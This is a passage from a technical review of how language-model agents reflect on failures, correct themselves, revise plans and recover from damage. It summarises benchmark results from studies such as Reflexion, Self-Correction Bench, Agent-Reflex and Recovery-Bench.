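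Reflexion did not help everywhere. On the WebShop shopping test, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that the method struggles when success requires trying very different approaches, such as new search terms. Starchat-beta, a weak open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion.

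### Reflecting on a draft or during a run

*Self-Refine* (2023) applies a similar idea to a model's own drafts. One model writes a draft, then repeatedly comments on it and revises it until it meets a stopping condition. The method needs three prompts and no training. It suits work that exists only as text, such as a reply in a conversation or a program that should run faster, because replacing a draft has no side effects. But the comments come from the model that wrote the draft, so they may contain no new information.

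An agent can also reflect during a run, after each action. It then has new evidence, such as a screenshot, but it may misjudge that evidence, and it can't start afresh because its earlier actions have already taken effect. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) examined runs in which GUI-Owl-32B, a model trained to operate computers, reflected on each action. Of 223 failed runs, 43 failed because the model misread what had changed on the screen when reflecting, and another 18 because it read the change correctly but misjudged whether the action had worked. Together, these errors caused 27% of the failures. A new method that marked the location of the action and the changed parts of the screen reduced this to 27 of 199 failures, or 14%. Most of the improvement came from fewer misreadings of the screen, while wrong judgements fell only from 18 to 13.

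A reflection also has to identify the cause of a failure. *BenchTrace* (2026) found that agents were better at avoiding an earlier failure if they had noticed the mistake, located it and explained it correctly in their reflection. Noticing that something had gone wrong made no difference by itself, and reflections that located the mistake without explaining it correctly were associated with worse results. A wrong explanation may lead an agent to change something that was working.

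### Self-correction without outside feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the view, encouraged by Reflexion and similar methods, that language models could correct their own reasoning. They argued that the gains on reasoning tests came largely from access to the correct answers, which some earlier studies had used to decide when a model should stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without this access on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

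| Model and test | First answer | Revised, answer key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

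With the answer key, accuracy cannot fall, because the model revises only wrong answers. It would rise even if the model guessed. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Without the answer key, the model also revises correct answers. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, x the share of correct answers that the model spoils, and y the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy then changes by

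(1 − a)y − ax

The more accurate a model is to begin with, the more selective its revisions have to be. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, accuracy rises only if the share of wrong answers fixed is more than 21 times the share of correct answers spoiled. *Self-Contrast* (2024) found that reflection on GSM8K fixed 48 of 317 wrong answers (15%) but spoiled 52 correct ones (about 5%), which cancelled the gain.

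The size of the loss depends on the model and the prompt. One prompt that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. They also tried three prompts with more neutral wording on 200 questions per test. After two rounds of self-correction, GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in these 2023 experiments, answered one to six fewer questions correctly per test, while Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

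Huang and colleagues found two other ways earlier studies had overstated the benefit. In one of Self-Refine's tests, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised the share of words it used from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not clearly told the model to use all the words. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first draft used 81.8% of the words, and revision lowered the share to 75.1%. Earlier studies had also compared methods that used different amounts of computation. When both methods used nine responses, a debate among several copies of a model got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right, while a majority vote among independent answers got 88.2%.

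A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), reached a similar conclusion from the wider literature. It found no study in which a model corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted language model. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for it, or when the task was unusually suitable. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, by Li, Yang and Ettinger, found that reflection without outside feedback improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lowered them on HotpotQA.

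These studies mostly tested single answers, whereas an agent gets feedback from its tools. Their findings apply to agents when that feedback doesn't show whether the work is correct, as when the web shop's importer finishes without errors but the agent still has to judge whether the prices are right.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it does not use knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues its own reply, which already begins with the wrong answer. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently knows the right answer.

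Tsui measured the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%. The tests covered 286 trivial questions, 1,313 mathematics solutions with planted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had made.

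Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, compared with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, but less.

The comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as whose error it is. A model has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after its own finished answer, as it did in the example with 1 and 1. Adding "Wait" makes it unlikely to stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position.

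The blind spot also explains only a small part of the errors that models make on their own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, presented them as someone else's, and found that the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Getting a model to look again would therefore repair far less than 89.3% of its real mistakes.

A similar gap appears when models use tools. In *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built ReflecTool-Bench from 968 dialogues in which a user and an assistant work with 88 tools, and planted errors in both sides' turns. The 12 models tested reliably identified the user's errors but struggled with the assistant's. They also did much worse when they had to deal with their own errors than when they reviewed another dialogue. Part of that difference may come from the task,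 since the models had to repair their own errors but only diagnose those in other dialogues.

### Two explanations of the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common collections of example answers used to train chat models, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that often introduce corrections. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example. When Tsui trained a model further on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

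Tsui also examined the internal activity of two small models, from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. This activity differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting the activity along the direction of this difference made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" worked largely through a different mechanism, so the speaker's role only partly explains why models fail to correct their own errors.

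Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each step changes an internal state that influences the next. Let J_t be the matrix that describes how a small change in the state before step t alters the state after it. Over T steps, the combined effect is

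F_T = J_T · … · J_2 · J_1

The spectral radius of this matrix, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. In their account, an error fades if ρ is below 1, and the model can then correct it. If ρ is 1 or more, the error keeps shaping the text that follows, so the model fails to detect it. They report that this predicts measured blind spots to within about 3%.

The argument has a serious flaw. It implies that a word such as "Wait" restores self-correction if its strength, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For any model with a blind spot, ρ is at least 1, so this threshold is zero or negative and every word should work. Yet Tsui found that some words work better than others. The proof also derives the opposite condition, that κ must be below the threshold. The idea that errors persist in a model's internal state is plausible and compatible with Tsui's training-data explanation, since training shapes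 that state, but only Tsui's explanation has direct experimental support.

### Agent-Reflex

If models rarely correct themselves because they have seen few corrections, training on corrections should help agents too. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

To collect realistic failures, the researchers ran agents on nine benchmarks and recorded 24,510 error messages. About a third reported an unavailable server, 18% a permission problem and 15% a timeout. The researchers built 557 simulated environments modelled on widely used online services and replaced about one in five tool results with an error of this kind. Nine models attempted the tasks. A stronger model then compared successful and failed runs of the same task and wrote 1,170 short lessons. One lesson for a hotel-booking service is that creating a payment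 link starts a booking but does not show that anyone has paid.

The second stage turned these lessons into training examples, in three ways.

- The harness restored a failed run to the moment before its first mistake, showed Qwen3-8B the relevant lesson and let it continue.
- The model started the whole task again with the lesson.
- A simulated user corrected the model after its mistake. Some of this advice was deliberately wrong, so that the model would not learn to obey every correction.

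Dong and colleagues kept a run only if a program confirmed that the task was complete. They deleted the lessons from the first two kinds of example, so the model learned to act well without seeing them. Including ordinary successful runs, they had about 54,000 examples.

The third stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each task eight times, twice with faulty tools, and learned from the results. Success or failure at the end of a long run says little about which step mattered. To add detail, the system compared how likely the model was to choose each piece of its output with and without the lesson:

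Δ = log p(output | history, lesson) − log p(output | history)

Training put more weight on the choices that the lesson made more likely.

The table gives scores on five tool-use benchmarks. ExpeL, a 2024 method, collects written lessons across tasks and retrieves similar past runs. EnvScaler trains the same model in many simulated environments without teaching it to reflect.

| Method (all with Qwen3-8B) | VitaBench | τ²-Bench | BFCL V4 | ACEBench | ToolSandbox | Average |
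|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 11.4 | 26.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 | 69.1 | 40.2 |
| Reflexion | 6.8 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 44.7 |
| ExpeL | 7.3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 63.0 | 37.9 |
| EnvScaler | 15.8 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 50.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 17.5 | 62.1 | 52.9 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 58.6 |

On VitaBench, which has the longest tasks, both Reflexion and ExpeL scored below the model they were built on. Dong and colleagues argue that when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result, the critique tends to repeat the failed plan, because the model that failed also writes the critique and nothing contradicts the plan.

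The other results support this only in part. Reflexion beat the plain model on the other four benchmarks. It also beat the plain model, 7.8 to 3.3, in a version of VitaBench with faulty tool results. But when the simulated user was confusing or contradictory, Reflexion scored only 0.2, against 5.5 for the plain model.

Most of the loss on ordinary VitaBench came from one of its four parts, tasks set in shops and restaurants, where the score fell from 24.8 to 11.0. Agent-World, a training method that does not rely on reflection, also scored 11.0 on that part. Dong and colleagues took most of the scores for other methods from earlier papers, so differences in testing may explain some of the loss. The result suggests that written reflection can hurt performance on long tasks, but does not show that this usually happens.

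Agent-Reflex improved on the plain model by 18.4 points on average. EnvScaler gained 10.7 points from practice in simulated environments, so a good part of Agent-Reflex's improvement probably comes from practice in general. The examples of repairing a run from just before its first mistake seem to matter most, since removing them lowered the score on a noisy version of τ²-Bench more than removing any other component, from 45.9 to 41.3. The trained model was still far behind larger ones on the longest tasks, where Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.6.

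### Prompted reflection in models that already reason

Today's strongest models reason at length before they act, and they often check their own steps without being prompted. Training already gives them much of the benefit that older models got from "Wait", so merely prompting the newer models to check their work may add little.

However, longer reasoning has not made self-criticism reliable. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked eight frontier models to write scientific test questions that obeyed a set of rules, criticise them and try again. The first attempts produced about one valid question on average, and reflection improved the results modestly. The second attempt often broke the same rule as the first, and models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. Snorkel AI, a data company, also reports that accuracy fell when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini repeatedly criticised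 their own answers to visual puzzles.

Reflection can also change how an agent works more than it changes the result. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 research papers. They compared a fixed sequence of steps, an agent that used simple rules to check its results, and the same agent with written reflection added. Reflection substantially changed the agent's behaviour and took more time, but it improved the output only modestly. They ran each version once and had no complete list of correct answers, so even the modest gain is uncertain.

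Making reflections more structured does not necessarily make them more accurate. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, ran Reflexion with Qwen3-8B on 100 hard HotpotQA questions. The study compared free-text reflections with a fixed form, in which the software forced the model to choose one of five error types and state a rule for avoiding the error. Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with the fixed form, a difference just short of statistical significance. In 96 of the 100 first diagnoses, the model attributed the error to the format of its answer, and in 58 cases it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt.

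Remedies for specific failures seem to work better than a general request to reflect. *FAMA* (2026) classified the ways open models failed at customer-service tasks and chose remedies for each kind of failure. This approach consistently beat asking the same models to review and revise their work.

Reasoning also cannot supply information that the model lacks. The agents in *FeatureArc*, some built on current models, almost never noticed an earlier failure when nobody told them. Once a test or a person reports a failure, a written reflection can still help by carrying information into the next attempt. These notes matter most when the harness clears the agent's context, for instance to remove misleading traces of the first attempt, because only the stored notes remain.

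The content of those notes matters more than the act of reflecting. In the web shop, the agent would know what to change and what to repair if its note recorded that the German importer uses the same function, that its prices have decimal commas, and that the last import wrote wrong prices to the database. A note to be more careful with number formats would do little for the next attempt.

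## Making a plan, carrying it out and revising it

A note about a failure helps only if it changes what the agent does next. Some agents keep an explicit plan, so that one discovery can change many later steps. Revising the plan helps most when evidence from outside the model shows that the plan has failed.

### Planner, executor and check

A ReAct agent chooses one action at a time, and any plan it has exists only in its thoughts. A plan-and-execute agent splits the work between a planner and an executor, which can be two models or one model with two prompts.

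1. The planner reads the task and writes a list of subgoals.
2. The executor takes the first subgoal and chooses actions until it finishes or gets stuck.
3. A check compares the result with the subgoal. It can be a test, a rule in the harness or another call to a model.
4. If the subgoal is complete, the executor continues with the next one. If an action failed for a temporary reason, the executor retries it. If the plan no longer fits what the agent has found, the planner rewrites the remaining subgoals.

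In the web shop, the subgoals might be to find every use of the price function, change the function and run all the tests. The search shows that the German importer uses the function. The planner can then add a subgoal to handle decimal commas, but only if it receives this result and can revise its original plan.

Two designs from 2023 differ in whether they revise the plan during a task. ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", plans once, writing all the tool calls in advance with a placeholder wherever a call uses an earlier result. A program runs the calls and fills in the placeholders, and a final model call turns the results into an answer. AdaPlanner writes its plan as a short program with checks between the steps. If a check fails, the model rewrites the plan and continues from the point of failure.

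ReWOO reduces model calls and repeated reading. Suppose a task has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and needs ten tool calls, each of which adds 200 tokens. A ReAct agent calls the model 11 times and rereads the growing record each time, which totals 22,000 tokens. ReWOO calls the model twice and reads 4,000 tokens. But ReWOO is open-loop, so if the first search finds nothing useful, the other nine calls run anyway.

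### When to replan

An agent that can revise its plan needs a rule for when to do so.

| Trigger | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | A planning call for each action | The plan can keep changing without good reason |
| A failed action | A planning call only after a failure | Silent errors never trigger it |
| A condition for the next step does not hold | A check before each step or subgoal | The agent has to know the conditions |

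Fikes's 1971 robot program had a complete list of conditions and checked them before every action, but a language-model agent usually has to work out for itself what a step depends on. Some agents replan for more than one reason. In *PreFlect* (2026), the agent replans when its progress stalls or the plan turns out to be unworkable. It first writes down why the current plan has stopped working, then looks for risks in the new one.

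Many designs rely on the executor to report that it is stuck, but it may fail to do so. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, gave GPT-5.6-sol subgoals that it could not carry out in grid puzzles. The model handed control back to the planner in its first response only 0.4% of the time, compared with 94.5% when the prompt also stated the relevant facts about the puzzle. It could act on the facts when they were stated but did not extract them from the image.

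Replanning can also help because the agent has learned more since making its first plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that one round of replanning after exploring a website substantially raised the success rate. Yet the new plans looked less like human ones, with perfect matches falling from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language. Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can carry a plan out.

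### Patching a plan or starting again

An agent with a broken plan can patch it, write a new one, or abandon the goal and perhaps ask a person for help. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, worked out when each choice is best. Suppose a plan has n actions and the damage reaches a share d of them. Patching beats replanning as long as

c_R(d) + Δ(d) + σnδ_R(d) < c_P + σnδ_P

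Here c_R and c_P are the amounts of computation that patching and replanning require, and Δ is the quality lost by patching instead of finding the best new plan. The terms δ_R and δ_P measure how much patching and replanning change the old plan, per action, and σ is the burden each change places on people or systems that rely on the plan.

The left side grows with the damage, so there is usually a threshold above which the agent should stop patching. With Tewari's example values for a 30-action plan, the threshold is about 32% of the plan if changes carry no penalty for others. If each change carries a penalty of 0.25, on a scale where computing a new plan counts as 3, the threshold rises to about 65%.

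A failed action affects more of the plan when more actions depend on each other. If one random action fails in a plan of n actions, the agent has to recheck 1 + R/n actions on average, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or indirectly. That average is 15.5 for a single chain of 30 actions and 5.5 for three separate chains of ten.

As language models get cheaper, c_P falls and so does the threshold. In Tewari's model, once replanning is free, the only reason to keep a damaged plan is that others depend on it. Tewari checked the mathematics by computer but did not run any agents.

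In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 cases in which a flight, hotel or attraction in an accepted itinerary became unavailable. In 125 of them, no valid trip remained and the right response was to say so. One system replanned the whole trip, using a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to find an itinerary. Another repaired the old itinerary using a classical planning program and no language model.

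With Gemini 3.8 Flash, full replanning got 97.0% of the cases right and patching got 96.8%, a difference of one case. But successful replanning changed 6.6 items on average and kept 65% of the itinerary, while successful patching changed one item and kept 93%. In a third system, a language model edited the itinerary directly and got 67% to 89% of the cases right, depending on the model.

The replanner gave no preference to solutions that resembled the old itinerary, so a better replanner might change less of it. All the systems also received a list of what had become unavailable, so they did not have to notice or locate the problem themselves. In a separate set of 200 cases with several cancellations at once, full replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate. This fits Tewari's prediction that deeper damage favours a new plan.

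### Can a model check its own plan?

An agent that rewrites its plan also has to judge whether the new plan will work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models cannot do this reliably. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes them as good sources of ideas that come with no guarantees, and sees no basis for assuming they can correct wrong guesses by criticising themselves.

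*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes plans and external critics check them. A critic can be a person, a simulator, or a program that checks plans against a formal description of the actions. When a critic finds an error, the model receives it as feedback and proposes another plan. If the critics are sound, any plan they accept is correct even if the model is unreliable, but the model may never propose a plan they accept.

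Early results supported Kambhampati. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 failed badly on a block-stacking puzzle with disguised names, and that feedback from an external verifier improved plans. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did better than earlier ones but was unreliable on harder problems and still produced plans for most of the unsolvable problems.

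Some language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight areas, such as stacking blocks and transporting goods. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini still solved 231 when every name in the problems was replaced with a random string.

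The totals don't show the large differences between areas. Gemini solved all 45 problems in the Spanner area, where the best classical planner solved 30, but only 16 of the 45 in the Rovers area, where the planner solved 31. The classical planners also needed far less computing power.

Kambhampati's doubts about self-checking have held up better. Luo and colleagues' terminal agents often approved their own wrong solutions. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and the experiment did not test whether it could recognise those failures. External critics are therefore still useful, but most agent tasks have no formal description for a critic to use. For the web shop, someone would have to write one in advance, including the fact that German price lists use decimal commas.

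### A stack of goals

Without an external critic, the harness has to rely on the model to check its own work. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model with narrow questions, and each answer triggers a fixed change in the plan.

The plan is a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. The harness prompts the model to check the current goal whenever that goal changes, an action fails or the environment changes in a way that matters. The model judges whether the goal serves the task and whether the agent can carry it out now. If the agent lacks something it needs, the harness adds that to the stack as a new goal. If the goal doesn't serve the task, the harness removes it and returns to the parent goal beneath it.

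After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model has to choose one of four causes.

| Cause of the failure | Change to the plan |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | Add it to the top of the stack |
| The agent divided the task badly | Return to the parent goal |
| The fault is temporary | Try again, up to a limit |
| The current path cannot work | Mark it as failed and return to the parent goal |

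In one example from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the agent had to request $13 from Stacy through the payment app Venmo, with a public note about a meal.

1. The model judged that the request served the task but that the agent first had to log in, so the harness added the login as a goal.
2. The agent logged in and received an access token.
3. It tried to look up Stacy, but its searches kept failing because the search terms were in the wrong form.
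4. The model attributed the failures to a bad division of the task, and the harness returned to the parent goal, the payment request.
5. The agent read the instructions for payment requests, sent the request and passed all seven tests.

An agent using ReflAct, a comparison method in which the model reflects before each action, sent Stacy money instead of requesting it. Liu and colleagues note that their diagnosis did not detect this kind of mistake because it responded only to the failed searches. Returning to a parent goal also changes only the plan, so it would not have reversed a payment the agent had already sent.

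The table compares success rates with ReAct and with the Verify-Backtrack Loop. ScienceWorld is a set of simple simulated experiments.

| Model | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, harder | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.3% → 35.7% | 8.6% → 30.7% | 81.3% → 87.3% | 33.2% → 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% → 50.0% | 30.2% → 31.7% | 85.1% → 94.8% | 50.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.1% → 66.1% | 56.1% → 60.0% | 84.3% → 94.8% | 57.8% → 71.6% |

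The method helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On the harder AppWorld tasks, it added 22 percentage points with the small Qwen model and 1.4 points (six of 417 tasks) with GPT-4o. Stronger models did not always gain less. DeepSeek gained more than Qwen on ALFWorld and almost as much on ScienceWorld. All three models are far behind today's best, so the results can't show whether the method would help the best models.

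Liu and colleagues gave every method the same limits on actions and model calls but did not match the amount of text processed. With Qwen, the new method used twice as many tokens as ReAct on the harder AppWorld tasks and 2.4 times as many on ScienceWorld. If ReAct made two independent attempts at each task and a perfect judge chose the better one, its success rate on the harder AppWorld tasks would rise to about 16.5%, still far below the new method's 30.7%. On ScienceWorld it would reach 55%, above the new method's 47.4%, so extra computation could explain the gain there.

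The prompts may explain part of the AppWorld gain. Every agent saw a worked example that included a login, but only the new method had a separate check that prompted the model to look for a missing login. Adding missing steps probably helped more than backtracking, since the method added a prerequisite in 34% to 94% of AppWorld runs, depending on the model and the difficulty, and returned to a parent goal in only 4% to 27%.

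The stack can also lower performance when part of it is missing. When Liu and colleagues removed either the regular check or the diagnosis, DeepSeek's success rate on the harder AppWorld tasks fell to about 52%, below the 56% it reached with plain ReAct.

### When planner and executor disagree

If the planner and executor are separate models, they can interpret the same situation differently. Li and colleagues had both models describe in a fixed format what they saw, such as the positions of the boxes in a puzzle, and used a program to compare the descriptions. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 contradicted each other at 26.5% of handovers, and two copies of GPT-5.6-sol did so at 41.6%. Across the model pairs, 85% of failed runs contained at least one contradiction.

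The 85% figure is weak evidence that contradictions cause failure. If two models disagree at 26.5% of handovers, independently each time, a run with six handovers has an 84% chance of at least one disagreement, whether or not it succeeds. In a stronger test, the planner and executor were given the true state of the puzzle. With GPT-5.6-sol as planner and GPT-5.6-terra as executor, disagreement fell from 61.9% to 7.3% and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. Better agreement may not explain the whole improvement, because accurate information would also help an agent working alone.

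Consistent Plan-Act does not need the true state. When the two models' descriptions conflict, the harness pauses the task and shows them the conflicting details. They look again, discuss the conflict and revise their descriptions until they agree or reach a limit. With the same pair of models, this raised the success rate on MiniGrid, a set of small grid-world tasks, from 38.6% to 54.4%.

On 361 ordinary desktop tasks, the gain over the better of ReAct and the plain planner-executor design was only 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, or three to four tasks. A desktop has many more details than a grid puzzle, so a short fixed description may leave out important ones. Much of the disagreement in the puzzles came from misreading images. When two copies of GPT-5.6-sol received the state as text, they disagreed at only 2.5% of handovers. Two models can also agree on a false description, and comparing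 their reports cannot detect that error.

### Repairing the part that spreads the error

Even if the planner and executor agree about the current state, the cause of a failure may lie many steps back. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (Song and Cai, 2027) represents a failed run as a network that links each decision to the later ones that depend on it. Its method, ReCore, searches for the small connected part of the network that spreads the error. In the web shop, that part would include the edit to the price function, while the failing importer test is a symptom.

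The model tracks errors in the decisions and errors in the links between them, such as a decision that uses the wrong earlier result. L_X and M_A describe how strongly decision errors and link errors carry over from one step to the next. L_A and M_X describe how strongly each kind of error causes the other. The growth factor per step is

ρ = (L_X + M_A + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4·L_A·M_X)) / 2

If L_X and M_A are both 0.8, each kind of error would fade on its own. But if L_A and M_X are also both 0.3, ρ is 1.1, so together the errors can grow by 10% per step.

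ReCore starts from decisions that seem likely to spread errors and adds neighbouring ones that help lower ρ. A language model then examines only the selected decisions. On artificial networks of 22 to 30 decisions, GPT-4o-mini identified the original error 50% of the time when given the selected part and 24% when given the whole network.

In a simulation of 200 cases, ReCore led to recovery in 62.5% of them. A much simpler method, repairing the three decisions with the largest errors, led to recovery in 62.0% and used fewer than half as many tokens. ReCore was much better at keeping errors small over many further steps, but the simulation spread errors according to the same model that ReCore uses to choose what to repair. The simulation also repaired errors by setting them to zero, so it did not test whether an agent could fix them.

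In the artificial networks, every decision came with a numerical error score, which real runs do not provide. Song and Cai also tested ReCore on 30 recorded failures of multi-agent systems without such scores, and its selection included the mistaken step in 80% of them. Naming the exact step is harder. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested several methods on seven datasets, and the best found the critical step in an average of 34% of failed runs. An agent that tries to repair only part of its plan will therefore often choose the wrong part.

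### One changed instruction in Codex

A much simpler change can also help. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction to an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Instead of working until it had completed the task, Codex was to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. Nobody answered the reports, but a script then sent Codex a reminder of the goal, a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary and an instruction to continue.

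The new instruction raised the average score in all four comparisons on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover, and in seven of eight on mazes. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.25.

Rodionov also tested two agents with software written for ARC-AGI-3. One added scripted restarts to the new instruction. The other sorted its observations by level and attempt, and had to keep a written description of how each game worked. The scores depend on the levels completed and the number of actions used.

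| Model and reasoning effort | Original instruction | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Codex already had instructions in its task description to restart after losing a game and to avoid other restarts. This trigger was simple enough to check in a few lines of code, and moving the decision from the model to a script closed between a third and three fifths of the gap to the specialised agent.

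The specialised agent's lead over the stop-and-report version shrank from 18 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 7 with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort. But the stronger model had less room to improve, and a good harness still helped it. The specialised agent closed 28% of the gap between the stop-and-report version's score and a perfect 100 with GPT-5.5, and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol.

Some of the benefit may come from extra computation, which Rodionov did not match across versions. On ARC-AGI-3, the stop-and-report version cost 2% to 52% more than the version with the original instruction. The specialised agent cost 4.5 times as much as the stop-and-report version with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 1.5 times as much with GPT-5.6-sol at maximum effort. Success could also explain part of the extra cost, because an agent that reaches more levels has more to do.

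Rahman and colleagues studied runs from two or three harnesses for each kind of task, and they attribute differences in recovery to feedback from the environment. The gains from better harnesses are compatible with this, because in AppWorld and ARC-AGI-3 the harness helped the agent respond to signals the environment already gave, such as a refused request or a lost game. An agent that replans only after such a signal would still miss the web shop's wrong prices until a test failed.

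## Undoing damage: resets, checkpoints and rollback

A better plan doesn't undo what an agent has already done. In the web shop, the wrong prices stay in the database and the mistaken assumption about commas stays in the agent's context.

How to reverse the damage depends on where it is. The harness can remove or replace anything in the agent's context, and it can restore the agent's files if it saved a copy. But it can't restore a customer's bank account or recall an email, so the agent has to counteract the original action with a new one. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined.

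### Starting from a failed run

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early test of how much the remains of a failed attempt hinder an agent. The researchers ran gpt-4o-mini, a weak model, on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the failed runs. Five stronger models then took over those tasks, starting with the files and the record of actions that gpt-4o-mini left.

The models solved an average of 26.3% of the tasks in the original Terminal-Bench and 11.2% in Recovery-Bench. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest original score, 34.8%, but came third at recovery, behind GPT-5, which came first despite solving only 20.2% of the original tasks. The workshop paper *Recovery-Bench* concludes that working from a failed state is a different ability from solving a task from scratch.

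Letta uses the term context pollution for what a failure leaves behind in an agent's working context, such as wrong actions, misleading reasoning and damaged files. To separate their effects, the researchers compared three starting points. Models that received only the altered files did worse than models that started afresh. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered the scores further, and adding the full record lowered them most. The full record showed how the damage happened, but it evidently misled the models more than it helped them.

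Some of the fall from 26.3% to 11.2% may come from the choice of tasks, because Recovery-Bench leaves out any run in which gpt-4o-mini succeeded, and those tasks were probably easy. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because gpt-4o-mini would have had to solve 17% of the tasks, and the other models would have had to solve all of those tasks too.

Letta sells software that manages agents' memory and context, so it has a commercial interest in showing that polluted context is a problem. The models tested are also old. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had scored about 75% on a later version of the benchmark, according to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The scores are therefore weak evidence about today's agents, but newer experiments have examined the same question.

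### Why hiding a mistake can backfire

Mistakes left in the context can raise a model's later error rate, which is a reason to delete them, but deletion also removes evidence of damage that the agent still has to repair. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the record looks clean but the damage remains.

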